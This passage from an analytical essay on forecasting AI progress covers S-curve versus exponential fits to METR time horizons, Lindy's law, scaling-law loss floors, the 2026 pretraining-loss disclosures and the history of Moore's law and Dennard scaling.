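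This two-part model has a mean squared error of 204 with S-curves for both parts and 2,875 with exponentials for both. Ge and colleagues take the difference as a sign that S-curves are more plausible. However, if γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version becomes a single exponential like METR's, which had an error of 340. The exponential version could have come close to 340 too, so its much larger error must come at least partly from the fitting method, which matched the models' success rates on tasks rather than their horizons in minutes.

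The paper also proves a theorem about multiplying S-curves. The theorem covers k technologies with identical S-curves whose steepest points are equally spaced in time. Early on, each one grows like e^x, where x is time, so their product grows like e^(kx). As each technology levels off, it stops contributing to growth. With three technologies, the product grows about 20-fold per unit of time, then about 7-fold, then about 2.7-fold, and then levels off.

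In this simplified version, growth can only slow down, but METR's horizons have grown faster since 2023 than before. The two-part model can produce this speed-up because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning add little at first and a lot later, but the theorem leaves that term out. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of technologies, each with a ceiling, so it can't show that AI progress has a ceiling.

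Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and do not claim to have shown that AI is levelling off. They say that data alone can't rule out either view, and that the assumption that abilities multiply needs much more testing. They are less cautious in their abstract, where they argue that the data do not support exponential growth even in the shorter term.

### The models that came next

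The single logistic curve, which had a ceiling of a little over three hours, failed quickly. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of about five hours, although that measurement was uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours. METR had by then enlarged its set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 2.3 to 3.6 hours. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion puts it at about five hours, which is still less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6 and roughly equal to the bottom of that estimate's confidence interval. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly finish tasks of about a working week.

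METR's original exponential also erred, in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasts made that January. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised the central forecast to 24 hours in case recent growth was faster, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours, or one working week. By early March, Cotra already thought the software engineering forecasts were much too conservative, and progress has been near the top of the forecast range.

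The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast diverged from METR's only in July 2026. According to Newsroom America, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. This counts against a plateau in 2026, at least for work that a computer can check. But Ge and colleagues expect a plateau only if no major breakthrough arrives. Unless "breakthrough" is defined in advance, their supporters can attribute any continued growth to one.

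### "The Sigmoids Won't Save You"

"Sigmoid" is another name for an S-curve. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that no process can grow exponentially forever, but he objects to the assumption that growth will flatten just when somebody analyses it.

Besides the curve fitted to METR's data, Alexander gives two examples. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would soon slow, but the rates kept falling. The International Energy Agency repeatedly forecast in its *World Energy Outlook* that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. These cases show that experts can predict a plateau too early many times in a row, but not how often they do so, because Alexander picked the most striking examples. He also mentions that South Korea's birth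 rate may have stopped falling the year before he wrote.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. For a process nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

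The calculation assumes that the observer comes across the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend is a years old and will last L years in total, the fraction already over, a/L, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next b years if L is less than a + b, or equivalently if a/L is greater than a/(a + b). The chance of that is

1 − a/(a + b) = b/(a + b)

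With a = 7 and b = 2, this is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. With b = 7 it is 50%, so the trend is as likely as not to last another seven years.

Alexander says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median under his formula. The mean is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to very long continuations. He assumes a Pareto distribution, a family of curves in which long durations remain fairly likely, and says he doesn't know what this means for AI. The estimate also depends on which Pareto distribution is used. One with a mean of seven more years gives a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years (1 − (7/9)²).

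The starting date matters as well:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, a landmark in image recognition | 14 years | 13% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, the start of "the scaling era" | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% |

If the trend changed in 2024, the last row fits Alexander's wording, because he says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. The 50% chance of another change includes the chance that growth speeds up again, so the chance of a plateau is below 50%.

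Lindy's law also fails when the observer's timing isn't random. People start plotting a trend because it has become impressive, and they publish predictions of a plateau when growth seems to be slowing. The law also fails when we know something about how long such processes last. Nobody expects an 80-year-old to live to 160, for example. Some of what drives AI progress is known, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as a complete mystery. If spending on compute has to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, seven more years of the trend would require spending to rise about 600-fold.

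The rule gives especially weak support for projections to very high levels. It gives a one in ten chance that a seven-year-old trend will last another 63 years. If time horizons doubled every seven months for those 63 years, they would grow by a factor of about 10^32, which is meaningless for a measure based on how long tasks take people.

Alexander argues that anyone who claims the trend will never reach some alarming level should either offer a model of what drives progress or accept Lindy's law as the default. But someone who claims that AI *will* reach that level needs a model just as much, because Lindy's law gives only a probability for how long the trend will last.

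### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used the kind of test that Ge and colleagues had too little data for. It fitted eight types of curve to the models available up to a certain date and checked how well each curve predicted later models, mainly those from the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. It did this for four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark.

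For the first three measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For METR's horizon, this suggests faster exponential growth since the first reasoning models came out in 2024.

On any single measure, several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Curves that nearly agree for six months can be far apart after ten years. Epoch AI also did not test a logistic curve. The results are good evidence that progress sped up, but they provide little evidence about whether it has a ceiling.

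WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

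Part of the change in METR's horizons could come from the scale itself. Lee puts the horizon at 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Between those dates, models passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult. Steady improvement in ability would have raised the horizon unusually fast in that range. This can't explain the acceleration in the ECI or the mathematics index, because neither uses human times.

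METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast from October 2025, which seems to be a second speed-up. Two apparent changes in about two years make it hard to treat AI progress since 2019 as one steady process that will continue.

### How several S-curves can look like one exponential

Suppose AI ability grows through a series of new technologies, each of which raises it tenfold over three years and then adds nothing more as the next takes over. Ability starts at 1 and reaches 10 after three years, 100 after six and 1,000 after nine. On a logarithmic chart, those points form a straight line, as they would for a single exponential. Measurements in between would show small waves around the line, but errors as large as METR's would hide them.

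Total ability has no ceiling as long as new technologies keep arriving, even though each technology has its own. If the fourth technology never arrives, growth stops at 1,000. A forecaster could not see this coming, because the slowdown before year nine looks just like the slowdowns before years three and six. If the fourth technology is more powerful or arrives early, growth speeds up instead.

Modis calls such sequences cascades. He finds that the best time to introduce a new process is when it is about 3% complete and the old one about 90%. At 3%, the new technology would hardly show up in overall results, so a forecaster relying on them could easily mistake the end of one technology for the end of progress.

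On this view, extending METR's trend means predicting that developers will keep finding improvements as important as reasoning. Ge and colleagues think this is sensible given the last decade, when breakthroughs were common, but see no guarantee that breakthroughs will stay common. Marketers used to ask Modis what would happen to his sales forecasts if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He would reply that competitors had done so many times during the period he had fitted, so the forecasts already allowed for it. The same reply works for AI if breakthroughs have been frequent and similar in size, but it is much weaker if the trend since 2019 depends on only two breakthroughs, as in the two-part model of base ability and reasoning.

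Airspeed records show how such a sequence can end. Alexander describes three or four generations of aircraft technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic reason to develop a faster one, and the record still stands.

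## Where do scaling laws lead if they are followed to the end?

Forecasters have no agreed equation for how AI ability grows, but they do have one for prediction error. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its training compute. The simplest form is

loss = E + a / C^b

where C is compute, and a and b are positive constants. E is the irreducible loss, the part of the error that no model could remove. The rest, a / C^b, is the reducible loss. It shrinks whenever compute grows, but it never reaches zero.

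### Three versions of the formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell very regularly as models, data and compute grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent b for compute was about 0.05, and their formula had no constant term E. Taken literally, the formula gives zero loss at infinite compute, which would mean a model could predict every word with certainty.

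"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) acknowledges that loss cannot keep falling toward zero, as its formulas predict. The paper's formulas for compute and data also contradict each other beyond roughly 10^24 calculations, where the predicted loss is about 1.7. It suggests that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point, but warns that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Developers have since used far more compute than that, and loss has kept falling.

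Part of the contradiction came from how developers were dividing their compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that the large models of the time had seen too little text for their size. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat a model four times its size that had used the same compute. Their formula separates the number of weights, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

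loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations. If a developer always splits compute optimally between N and D, the two terms shrink together and b is about 0.15.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI tried to reproduce this result in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Their own fit has an irreducible loss of 1.82 and a b of about 0.18. For Chinchilla itself, the original formula leaves 0.25 of reducible loss and the refit leaves 0.16, so two fits to the same experiments differ by more than a third on how much this 2022 model could still improve.

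### The cost of approaching the floor

To halve the reducible loss, a developer has to raise compute enough for C^b to double, which takes a factor of 2^(1/b). The exponent makes an enormous difference:

| Exponent b | Compute to halve the reducible loss | Compute to cut it to a tenth | Compute to cut it to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 million times | 10^20 times | 10^60 times |
| 0.15 | 100 times | 5 million times | 10^20 times |
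| 0.18 | 47 times | 360,000 times | 5 × 10^16 times |

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, each halving takes two years at an exponent of 0.15 and six years at 0.05.

The formula allows the reducible loss to be halved any number of times, so on a chart with that loss on a logarithmic axis, progress is a straight line that never ends. The total loss, however, only approaches E, its value with infinite compute. On the original formula, that would be a fall from Chinchilla's 1.94 to 1.69. These losses mean that Chinchilla gave the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 14%, and a perfect model would give it 18%. That gain could be small or immense, depending on what a model has to be able to do to achieve it, which the formula does not describe.

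"Infinite compute" also implies infinite data. If the supply of text stayed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the last term of the formula would stay at 0.16 however large the model became. Likewise, the model-size term would stay constant if the model stopped growing. Patel and Han (2026) note that leading developers train on up to 100 times more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards, so their models aren't following the curve from which forecasters take the exponent of 0.15.

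### Why nobody knows where the floor is

The 1.69 and the 1.82 come from fitting the formula to models whose losses were all well above those values, not from measurement. As with logistic ceilings, data far from a limit are weak evidence of where it is.

The fitted E may also be higher than the true unpredictability of the text. Suppose one document contains random serial numbers and another contains the digits of pi from the billionth place onward. Both look random to an ordinary reader. No predictor can do better than chance on the serial numbers, but one that did enough calculation could predict every digit in the second document. If none of the networks in an experiment has started to learn how to do this, the fitted E includes the loss on those digits as if it were irreducible. A better method could later achieve a loss below the fitted E.

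A loss floor fitted to one kind of text also can't be used for another. OpenAI's current test set comes from its own code, on which even GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99, far below the floor of 1.69. In a passage that Mint reproduces, OpenAI expects apparent progress to slow as its models approach the unknown floor for this code, and smaller gains to represent larger leaps in intelligence.

Projections depend heavily on where the floor is. The next table applies an exponent of 0.15 to OpenAI's numbers, with four guesses at the floor. The exponent comes from other text and other models, so only the contrast between the rows means much. OpenAI's best recent models have a loss of roughly 0.76, and OpenAI expects new abilities at 0.69.

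| Assumed floor | Share of GPT-3.5's reducible loss gone at 0.76 | Extra compute to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 33% | 3 times |
| 0.50 | 47% | 8 times |
| 0.65 | 68% | 850 times |
| 0.70 | 79% | no amount is enough |

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

AI companies had mostly kept their loss figures private. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record so that developers could use loss as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on loss levels they would not pass until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

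*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes Pachocki describing giving models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. He says groundbreaking results began to appear when OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

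In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models for METR, all tested on the same held-out code. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method. Techkoll, a Swedish technology site, reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR gives a range of four to ten.

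The loss would take over three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at the earlier rate, but only five and a half months at the later one. The later rate can't last long, because it would take the loss from 0.76 to zero within five years, or to a floor of 0.50, if there is one, in less than two. Under a scaling law, the decline should slow much sooner. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the reducible loss shrinks by a constant percentage, so it should fall by less each year. The scaling law alone therefore doesn't explain the acceleration.

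Microsoft then reported a single loss, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, which is close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies' numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft used the same text and tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, presented it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before then while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so nobody can tell from the curves which company has the better base models.

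### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

Most of the fall in loss during the slow period before 2026 came at the start, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As thezvi points out, the loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 (0.91) and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. It began to drop again with GPT-5.3.

That pattern suggests a delayed scale-up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud arrived at the bend in METR's chart. gw suggests that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and then used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know this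 happened, but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

The sizes are at least plausible. With the exponent of 0.15, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 6 times the effective compute if the floor is at 0.30, 18 times if it is at 0.50 and 240 times if it is at 0.65. Two years of missed growth at tenfold a year would leave a 100-fold backlog. Unless the floor is quite close to 0.76, catching up on two lost years could therefore produce the whole drop with no change in the underlying pace of research. Anthropic's curve also fits this account, since a company whose loss had kept falling would have had less to catch up on.

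In a footnote to its post, described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR by contrast credits AI assistance with about 80% of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, but that estimate concerns how fast capabilities improve, not how fast the loss falls.

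The forecast depends on whether a backlog or AI assistance is the main cause of the fast decline. A company can use up a backlog only once, after which the loss should return to a slower decline. AI assistance could sustain the fast decline for as long as the models keep becoming better researchers. About nine months of data after the bend is not enough to tell which is the main cause.

Better algorithms could also be contributing alongside either cause. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports his view that many recent gains came from algorithms and that outsiders overestimate Anthropic's compute.

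"Algorithms" in this sense includes better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the public training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had reduced the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Together that is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year. This is well below the factor of three a year that Genewein and colleagues use for algorithms, though Patel and Han tested only small models and published methods. They also suspect that better model designs mattered mainly because they removed the failures that appear as models grow, which made very large training runs possible. If so, a company could go for years with little improvement and then gain a great deal at once, as gw believes OpenAI did.

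#### Could the drop be an artefact?

Patel and Han didn't compare their models by loss on one fixed text, because the models had trained on different data. A model trained on more text like the test will predict it better without being more capable in general. OpenAI's chart compares models this way. If its newer models trained on more code written in the style of OpenAI's own, their loss would fall for that reason alone. Anthropic's separate curve makes it less likely that this explains the whole change, but that curve also accelerates less.

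thezvi reports two further doubts. Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its held-out data set is small. A small sample would matter more if each model faced different text. Here all 13 had the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift every point in roughly the same way and could hardly create a bend in 2026.

The other doubt arises because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so cutting the same text into fewer, longer tokens raises it. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 on the old one. This would hide progress in 2024 and make the early slope look too flat, so the ratio of seven could be too high. The tokenizer change can't account for the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.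 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies report loss per byte of text instead, which removes the problem.

The fall in 2026 is probably real, and a backlog probably accounts for much of it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the chart to support the claim in its title, and the chart does seem to support it. Raschka also asks for a version with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would settle more. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company moved further along the old scaling law or found a better one.

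### Why the capability index shows no matching break

If lower loss makes models more able, a sudden fall in loss should appear in measures of ability, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor a similar index built by METR bends in early 2026.

METR researchers proposed a reason on 5 December, in a note that Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens in a row to work through a problem. Progress in the second skill can raise test scores while the loss stays almost the same. Both indices let models write as much as they like before answering, so they reflect both kinds of progress. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens before 2026 and mainly in prediction since then, with the total rising at a steady rate throughout.

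Ability sped up in 2024 without a matching change in loss, and the reverse happened in 2026. Independent evidence supports the 2024 claim. The acceleration in capabilities that Epoch AI found that year came with heavier reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and more compute for each answer, while OpenAI's loss was flat.

The second half is harder to accept without further evidence, because it requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other took over. This might happen if a company moved its staff and computers back to pretraining, but METR offers the idea only as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its reports. It would help to test every model without letting it reason before answering. If METR's researchers are right, those scores should bend upwards in early 2026, as the loss bends downwards.

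A break in one company's curve may also be weak evidence about the field. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, separates the Epoch index by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when its speed also roughly doubled. The field's apparent acceleration in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times. OpenAI's break in loss could likewise be confined to one company, and a forecaster who projects it for the whole field would be mistaking a catch-up for a new trend.

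### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. The numbers below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its two successors also had almost equal losses, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

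Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A scaling law followed to its end would therefore describe a perfect base model, but not how capable a system developers could make from it through post-training.

Pachocki accepts that written-out reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering the loss. He sees post-training as drawing out abilities the base model already has. GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, and OpenAI built its reasoning models after noticing this. If he is right, the ability behind the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 was already latent in the base model. The table can't show whether it was, since latent and newly trained ability would produce the same scores. The difference matters for long projections. If post-training only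 draws out existing abilities, each level of loss has a maximum ability, and ability would eventually stop rising if loss stopped falling. If post-training creates new abilities, progress could continue even if prediction stopped improving.

Loss has also been a poor guide to which abilities will appear. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would arrive at these levels of loss, and thezvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that nobody predicted them. The levels were identified only afterwards. thezvi adds that loss and mathematical ability could both have improved because everything about the models was improving over time. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore best taken as a guess that surprises will continue. A list of expected abilities, written before any model reaches 0.70, would test whether loss can predict them.

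### Abilities in the last sliver of loss

nostalgebraist has separately argued that key abilities may lie in the last sliver of the loss. The reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with the abilities people care about.

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on difficult reasoning, such as the number at the end of a long derivation. If one model gives the right token a probability of 1% and another gives it 90%, the second model's loss on those tokens is lower by ln 90, or about 4.5. Averaged over the whole text, the difference is 0.00045. At OpenAI's pace before 2026, the loss fell by that much every eight days. A model could easily lower its loss by more than that by getting slightly better at predicting indentation and variable names.

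If networks learned things strictly in order of how much each reduces the loss, they would learn such reasoning near the end. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, cutting the reducible loss from 0.26 to 0.00045 would take more than 10^18 times the compute. The loss could look near its minimum while the most important abilities were still missing, and those abilities could then appear with changes in loss too small to see on a chart.

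Networks probably don't learn in such a strict order. The same reasoning skill can help with many kinds of token, including fairly easy ones, so a model may learn it early. The mathematical results at 0.76 also count against the strongest form of the argument, unless 0.76 is already close to the floor. With reinforcement learning, a developer can reward a model for the final number alone, which makes a skill worth 0.00045 in pretraining the whole aim of training. The argument is still right that nobody can tell from a model's distance from the floor which abilities it lacks.

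### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI tried to make that conversion anyway, in *The Direct Approach*. They asked how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. If a judge couldn't distinguish the two even after reading a whole scientific paper, the model could presumably write one.

The link to loss comes from information theory. If E is the true unpredictability of human text, then loss − E is the average amount of evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge that the model did not write it. A judge who starts with even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence:

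tokens needed = 2.2 / (loss − E)

By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla has a reducible loss of 0.25, so an ideal judge needs only about nine tokens to tell its text from human text. To pass as human for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a research paper, a model's text would need a reducible loss of 0.00022. If reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.15, reaching that level would take about 10^20 times Chinchilla's compute.

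No human judge is ideal, so Barnett and Besiroglu include a "slowdown" factor for how much more text a person needs. If people need 50 times more, the target rises to 0.011 and the extra compute falls to about a billion times, eleven orders of magnitude less than for an ideal judge. Replacing Hoffmann's formula with the 2024 refit lowers it further, to about 3 million times. The method turns a loss into a definite forecast, but that forecast depends mostly on the quantities people know least about: the floor, the exponent and the skill of the judge.

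Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper limit on the compute required, which makes more sense because a system can do a scientist's job without its writing being indistinguishable from a scientist's. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 became much more useful with no change in loss, in a way the method doesn't consider. The method also covers only matching the people who wrote the text, so it gives no estimate for surpassing them.

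### Does perfect prediction stop at human level?

Many people expect scaling laws to end at human level, because a model that learns only to predict human text is not trained to write anything better than people write. At the irreducible loss E, its output would be statistically identical to human writing, mistakes included, and more compute would not improve it.

Yudkowsky replies in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it. For example, each row of a table might give the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The person who made the table started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. Predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which for large enough numbers is far beyond any person. Scientific papers pose a milder version of the problem. The researchers ran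 an experiment and recorded the result, but a perfect predictor would have to anticipate as much of the result as the description of the experiment allows.

The reply is correct about a perfect predictor, but it gives less support to forecasts about real ones, because such tokens are rare and a trained network may never learn to predict them. The fitted E would then include the loss on them, as it would for the digits of pi, and the model could reach the end of its scaling law without being able to factor anything.

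A model that could predict a superhuman answer also would not necessarily give one. If a perfect predictor of human text were asked to continue a document titled as a proof of a famous open problem, it would usually produce a flawed proof, because most such documents contain one. The model might well have the knowledge needed for a correct proof, but accurate imitation would not require using it.

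Developers can still get past human level. If many people each solve a type of problem correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes differ, an accurate predictor of their answers gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and each wrong answer much less. A model that always chooses the most probable answer is then right nearly every time, which makes it better than any of the people it learned from. Reinforcement learning goes further, because it rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have written them. The model behind OpenAI's mathematical results was built on imperfect prediction, with a loss of about 0.76, yet it answered questions that no human text had answered.

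## How did earlier projections of computing power turn out?

A forecast can be scored only after its date has passed, and Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasting has few such cases to check its methods against. Computing hardware has many more, because engineers have published dated, numerical projections since the 1960s and most of those dates are long past.

### Moore's two projections

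Adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one, until manufacturing defects ruin too many of the chips. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, had drawn a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he expected the lowest-cost number of components per chip to keep doubling every year for at least ten years and to reach 65,000 by 1975.

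The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports that the number of components on a chip doubled nine times in the decade covered by Gordon Moore's 1965 projection, instead of the ten times he projected. The number grew roughly 500-fold, so the projection was about double the actual figure. Moore had not expected to be so accurate. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes him recalling that he was only trying to get across that the technology had a future.

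By 1975 Moore was at Intel and based his projection on the causes of past growth instead of simply extending the trend. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) splits the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines had made room for 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these account for a factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "device and circuit cleverness", mainly wasting less of the surface on wiring and isolation. Moore expected at most another factor of four from this cleverness, because the newest memory chips had little space left to save, but larger chips and finer lines could keep adding components. He concluded that doubling would slow to about once every two years by the end of the decade, and still expected several million components per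 chip within ten years.

Memory chips with about two million components went into production in the mid-1980s, slightly below that forecast. Doubling every year would have given 67 million by 1985. The slower rate then lasted far longer than the ten years Moore had considered. *Looking to the Future*, an article on the industry's forecasts, gives 15 billion transistors for NVIDIA's P100 chip in 2016. The increase from about 32,000 components in 1975 amounts to just under 19 doublings in 41 years, or one every 26 months. A forecast that assumed a doubling every 24 months would have been three times too high, over a period in which the number of components grew almost 500,000-fold.

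Moore's revision is a good argument for studying what drives a trend, since the chart alone didn't show that one cause was nearly used up. The industry also worked to make the forecast come true. From 1992 it published roadmaps of what suppliers had to achieve to stay on Moore's law, and it put a growing research effort into meeting them. Because an entire industry adopted Moore's law as its target, its success is weaker evidence for trends that nobody coordinates.

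### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes per second. For decades, clocks sped up as transistors shrank, and chips could stay reasonably cool because of Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM described in 1974.

Suppose engineers halve every dimension of a transistor and also halve its voltage. The energy of each switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. The capacitance halves and the squared voltage falls to a quarter, so each switch takes an eighth of the energy. The transistor can also switch twice as fast, and four times as many fit in the same area:

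power per unit area = ⅛ × 2 × 4 = 1 times the old value

The chip does eight times as much switching in the same area without producing more heat. But if the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch only halves, and the power per unit area rises to ½ × 2 × 4 = 4 times its old value.

In the early 2000s the supply voltage almost stopped falling. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) attributes this to leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even below the threshold voltage at which it turns on. Leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size, so they had to stop lowering it. With a fixed threshold, a lower supply voltage saves energy only by making the transistor slower. Another limit, described in Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition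 for Moore's law* (2026), was that the insulating layer inside the transistor leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

Engineers had expected leakage to become a problem, but they didn't know whether somebody would find a way around it. Dennard's 1974 paper already warned that leakage would not scale like a transistor's other properties, according to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum post on the history of the forecasts.

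The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), a consensus document from five regions, made forecasts up to 2016. The table compares some of them with what happened. The actual clock speed comes from *Dennard scaling* (jpluimers, 2025), a blog post quoting Wikipedia. The actual density and power are those of the P100.

| Measure in 2016 | 2001 forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
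| Fastest clock on the chip | 28.8 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| Supply voltage | 0.4 volts | about 1 volt |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 28.5 million | 24.6 million |
| Power of a high-performance chip | 288 watts | about 250 watts |

The density forecast was about 16% too high after 15 years, during which density grew nearly 30-fold. This compares a forecast for general processors with the P100, a graphics chip, so the match is looser than it looks. The clock speed forecast was still much further off, by a factor of seven.

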